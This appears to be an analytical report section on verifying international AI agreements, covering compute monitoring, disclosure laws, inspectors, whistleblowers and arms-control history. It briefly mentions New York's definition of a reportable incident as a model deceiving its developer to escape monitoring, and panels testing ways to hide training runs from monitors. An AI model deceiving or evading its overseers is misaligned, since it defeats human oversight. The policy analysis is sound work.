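In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate what governments could verify now and after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They think states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but expect five years of work to be enough. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate facility, checked by both sides, where they could analyze the results privately. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify.

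Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that this forecast would not depend on good luck. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. These assumptions make the technical conclusion more convincing, but the forecast still depends on governments starting to build the equipment. Five years is also a long time in AI, and well beyond OpenAI's own target date for automating much of its research.

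### Evidence that stays secret

Suppose inspectors detect a forbidden training run through network taps. They may be certain of the violation, but their evidence includes the company's trade secrets and perhaps some of its government's military secrets, so the treaty forbids them to publish it. A regulator could still fine the company, and a rival government could still retaliate, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors without seeing the evidence.

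Confidentiality is a bigger problem for stigma than for verification. Baker and colleagues want confidential methods because governments would otherwise refuse to take part. Their whistleblower programs are also "non-public", and they warn that third parties would find intelligence harder to check. Much of what makes monitoring acceptable to governments therefore keeps the evidence from those who would condemn a violation.

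Inspectors could publish a verdict without the data behind it, for example by using a device that reports only whether a run stayed below the limit. A zero-knowledge proof is a stricter cryptographic version of this idea, which lets one party confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. But the public would still have to trust the equipment and whoever installed it, and an accused government could say that its rivals had rigged the device. A seismogram is easier to defend because foreign scientists can examine it themselves.

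A state's refusal to cooperate is evidence that outsiders can see, and showing that a government turned inspectors away would not require revealing secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, and that a verifier might also presume the state had something to hide. Treating refusal as a breach seems sensible, but presuming a worse offense is dangerous because governments sometimes refuse inspections for other reasons.

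### What the law makes developers reveal

Some disclosure is already mandatory. The table lists the main duties, along with promises from American companies and bills that Congress had not passed by early December 2026.

| Rule and status | What developers reveal | Who receives it | What it mainly helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | That a model has passed or will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP; serious incidents; a summary of training data | The European Commission; the public gets the summary | That a large run took place, and whose it was |
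| California's frontier AI law, in force | Safety plans and reports on new models; serious incidents; risks from models used internally | The public gets the plans and model reports; a state office gets the rest | What risks the developer knew about |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and reports on new models; serious incidents | The public gets the plans and model reports; a new state office gets incident reports | What risks the developer knew about |
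| White House accord, voluntary | Information for an outside auditor; a timetable for safety controls | The auditor; the timetable is for announcement | Whether the company keeps its promises |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Models, for testing by independent organizations | The testers and a new federal regulator | What a model can do |
| SAFE AI bill, a discussion draft | Models, for testing by government staff inside the company | A new federal regulator | What a model can do, even before anyone uses it inside the company |

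The EU's duty to notify is the nearest thing to a public register of training runs. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. The list serves observability and attribution well, but passing the threshold is lawful, so it doesn't identify violators. The law applies to models that developers put on the EU market, so a powerful model that a laboratory kept for itself might never appear on the list.

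California requires more reporting on internal use. Large developers must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. The public has no right to see these summaries or the reports of serious incidents. From 2027 the office will publish yearly information about incidents, but with the reports combined and the companies' names left out, so the public won't be able to tell from it which company was responsible.

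New York's law follows California's closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that in March she signed amendments bringing it into line with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require the same safety plans and model reports. New York will also let members of the public report incidents.

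These laws could help show that a violation was intentional. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that large developers in New York will have to follow the safety plans they publish. A company that broke a published promise to stop when a model showed a certain ability would be much like the crew of the Eagle S, who sailed on after a warning. New York's definition of a reportable incident, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer's report of such an incident would prove that it had been warned.

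The American bills would give officials much more information. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest because government staff would test models before companies used them internally, and because regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is unclear how much the public would learn from any of these tests. Earlier bills have stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September.

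Outside auditors may arrive sooner through a voluntary agreement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called such voluntary steps progress but asked for compulsory, independent audits. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. That was an overstatement for models on sale, which anybody can try, but nearly true for unreleased ones.

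### Who could name a violator

If an international body made the finding, the public would not have to trust a rival government. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 33 arms-control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and found that two-country treaties nearly always had the parties inspect each other. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often. They argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politics. Syria still dismissed the findings of the chemical weapons investigators, but other governments could cite a detailed report that did not come from the US government.

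Such a body would need the power to start an inquiry on its own. Some treaties let members demand a surprise inspection of a suspect, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments have not used this right when a great power protected the suspect. Carter's reluctance to identify the source of the 1979 flash shows how strong the motive to ignore a suspected violation can be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. The body would also need permission to publish its conclusion, or members could suppress an embarrassing result. However, publicizing a violation that nobody can reverse may weaken the norm.

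Inspectors would be hard to hire. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at AI laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An underpaid inspector might miss a violation or hope for a job at the company being inspected.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument records, such as what executives said when they approved a training run. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, gave his photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. The public learned much more from them than from decades of official hints. Israeli agents then abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Few engineers would risk that, so protecting whistleblowers matters most in countries where reporting on a national AI project would count as treason.

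California's law forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risk for reporting it to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Those employees don't have the same protection if they go to a newspaper. This is a reasonable way to keep dangerous technical details out of print, but it leaves officials to decide whether to publicize a violation. An international body could receive a report, check it against chip records and publish its finding without naming the source. But if only 20 people had known about the training run, their employer could still narrow the source down to that group.

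### Access that exposes a weakness

The greatest drawback of giving inspectors access is that they may learn things a rival could use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit it in a war or an arms race.

In their model, a state can keep an agreement or secretly build a weapon. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that the secret project succeeds in a given period, $\tau$ the chance that monitors catch it if it has not succeeded, and $k$ its cost. Let $G$ be the value of success compared with punishment, and $S$ the reward for keeping the agreement, which the state loses if it succeeds or monitors catch it. Leaving aside the discount on later payoffs, the state keeps the agreement if

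$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \geq \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is what it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of $\lambda = 0.1$, $k = 1$, $S = 20$ and $G = 100$, monitors need at least a 39 percent chance of catching the project. If the weapon is worth twice as much, they need at least a 94 percent chance.

Suppose the state would feel unsafe if monitoring could catch more than 60 percent of violations, because inspectors would then see too many of its other secrets. An agreement is possible when the prize, $G$, is 100 but not when it is 200. In the full model, this upper limit would also fall as $G$ rose, since a larger prize makes the state more tempted to expel the inspectors and build the weapon openly. This would make an agreement on superintelligence harder to reach, because many people expect its value to the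 winner to be enormous.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at these sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors away from its AI data centers might be hiding a violation, or only the location of its military computers.

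The inspected state can also fear embarrassment. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they would have shown how little it had in store. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt British promises of protection. Meanwhile, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the construction.

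AI developers have valuable secrets to protect. A copy of a leading model's weights could save a rival billions of dollars, and records of how engineers trained it might be even more useful. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring could slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls it, especially if the monitoring equipment could also shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also list better lie detection as a possible aid to interviews, but admit that governments could abuse it.

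Stigma makes the dilemma worse because a skeptical public would want to see the inspected government's records for itself. The government might let a few foreign officials see them under strict rules, but it is much less likely to let the whole world see them.

### Three inspections or seven

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks this dilemma gets worse as each side responds to the other. A government that fears espionage restricts access. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, so politicians in the other country demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. His main example comes from the talks that led to the partial test ban of 1963.

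The negotiators had hoped to ban nuclear tests everywhere, including underground. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an early American figure of 20 inspections a year, or a fifth of the unidentified events in Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three. They withdrew that offer in late 1961, and a year later they hinted at two or three.

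Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, explained his side's reasoning in a letter of February 1963, preserved in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He had proposed one inspection for every five unidentified events, which meant 12 inspections a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were at most 60 such events. He thought better instruments could bring the number down to about eight to ten. He also worried that a small quota would be hard to use. With only three inspections a year, he argued, the Americans could never risk running out, and after the first there would be a "great debate" about using the others.

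Dean wrote the letter because the Soviet deputy foreign minister had said that Dean had already accepted three inspections, which Dean flatly denied. According to TIME's *World test ban chronology*, Washington lowered its demand to seven that month, while Moscow said it might agree to two or three.

The table shows how much difference the gap made, assuming that there were 60 unexplained events a year and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test at a site they inspected.

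| Secret tests in a year | Caught with 3 inspections | Caught with 7 | Caught with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% | 69% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections were clearly more useful than three, but neither number would have provided anything close to certainty. Daley concludes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Science had a slightly larger role than he suggests because of the American sampling rule, though no seismologist could say why one event in five was the right share.

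Politics also limited what either leader could concede. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, according to Burr and Montford, but his military chiefs doubted that anyone could verify a ban and wanted to keep testing. Khrushchev complained that the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The two sides also disagreed over how inspections would work, and in the end they left underground tests out of the treaty. Only these tests would have required inspectors, and they soon became routine.

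### Making access safer

Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare its large training runs in advance. Inspectors might only want to know whether a run stayed below a threshold, but the records they collected could also show how often a laboratory experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilize its computers. Better AI would let inspectors learn more from the same records, including old ones, so a monitoring system could become less acceptable as it improved.

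His main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected government should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on instead of relying on their promises to ignore everything else. The 1987 treaty that banned the SS-20 missile shows this can work. American officials first wanted "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Coe and Vaynman describe the later compromise, in which a sensor at a Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. About thirty American inspectors lived beside that factory for 13 years.

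Checking a computation is harder than checking a missile as it leaves a gate. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state. Even perfect filters would not stop spies from combining the official results with satellite photographs and job advertisements.

He would also have experts test the most worrying ways of cheating before politicians start arguing about them. During the test-ban talks, opponents could argue that a cheater might muffle an explosion in a huge cavern, and assume that everything would go right for the cheater. For AI, a panel could try to hide a training run, then publish its success rate but keep its methods secret. That would make exaggerated doubts harder to sustain, but only if both governments trusted the panel, and the results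 would go out of date whenever training methods improved.

Joint tests of monitoring equipment could begin before anyone agrees on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley admits that two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. He also wants monitoring during training, because if inspectors discover a violation only after the developer has copied the finished model, other countries have no time to prevent it.

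All this assumes that both governments want warning of each other's projects. Daley thinks they might if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that believed it was about to gain a permanent advantage would have little reason to let inspectors in, however well they protected its secrets.
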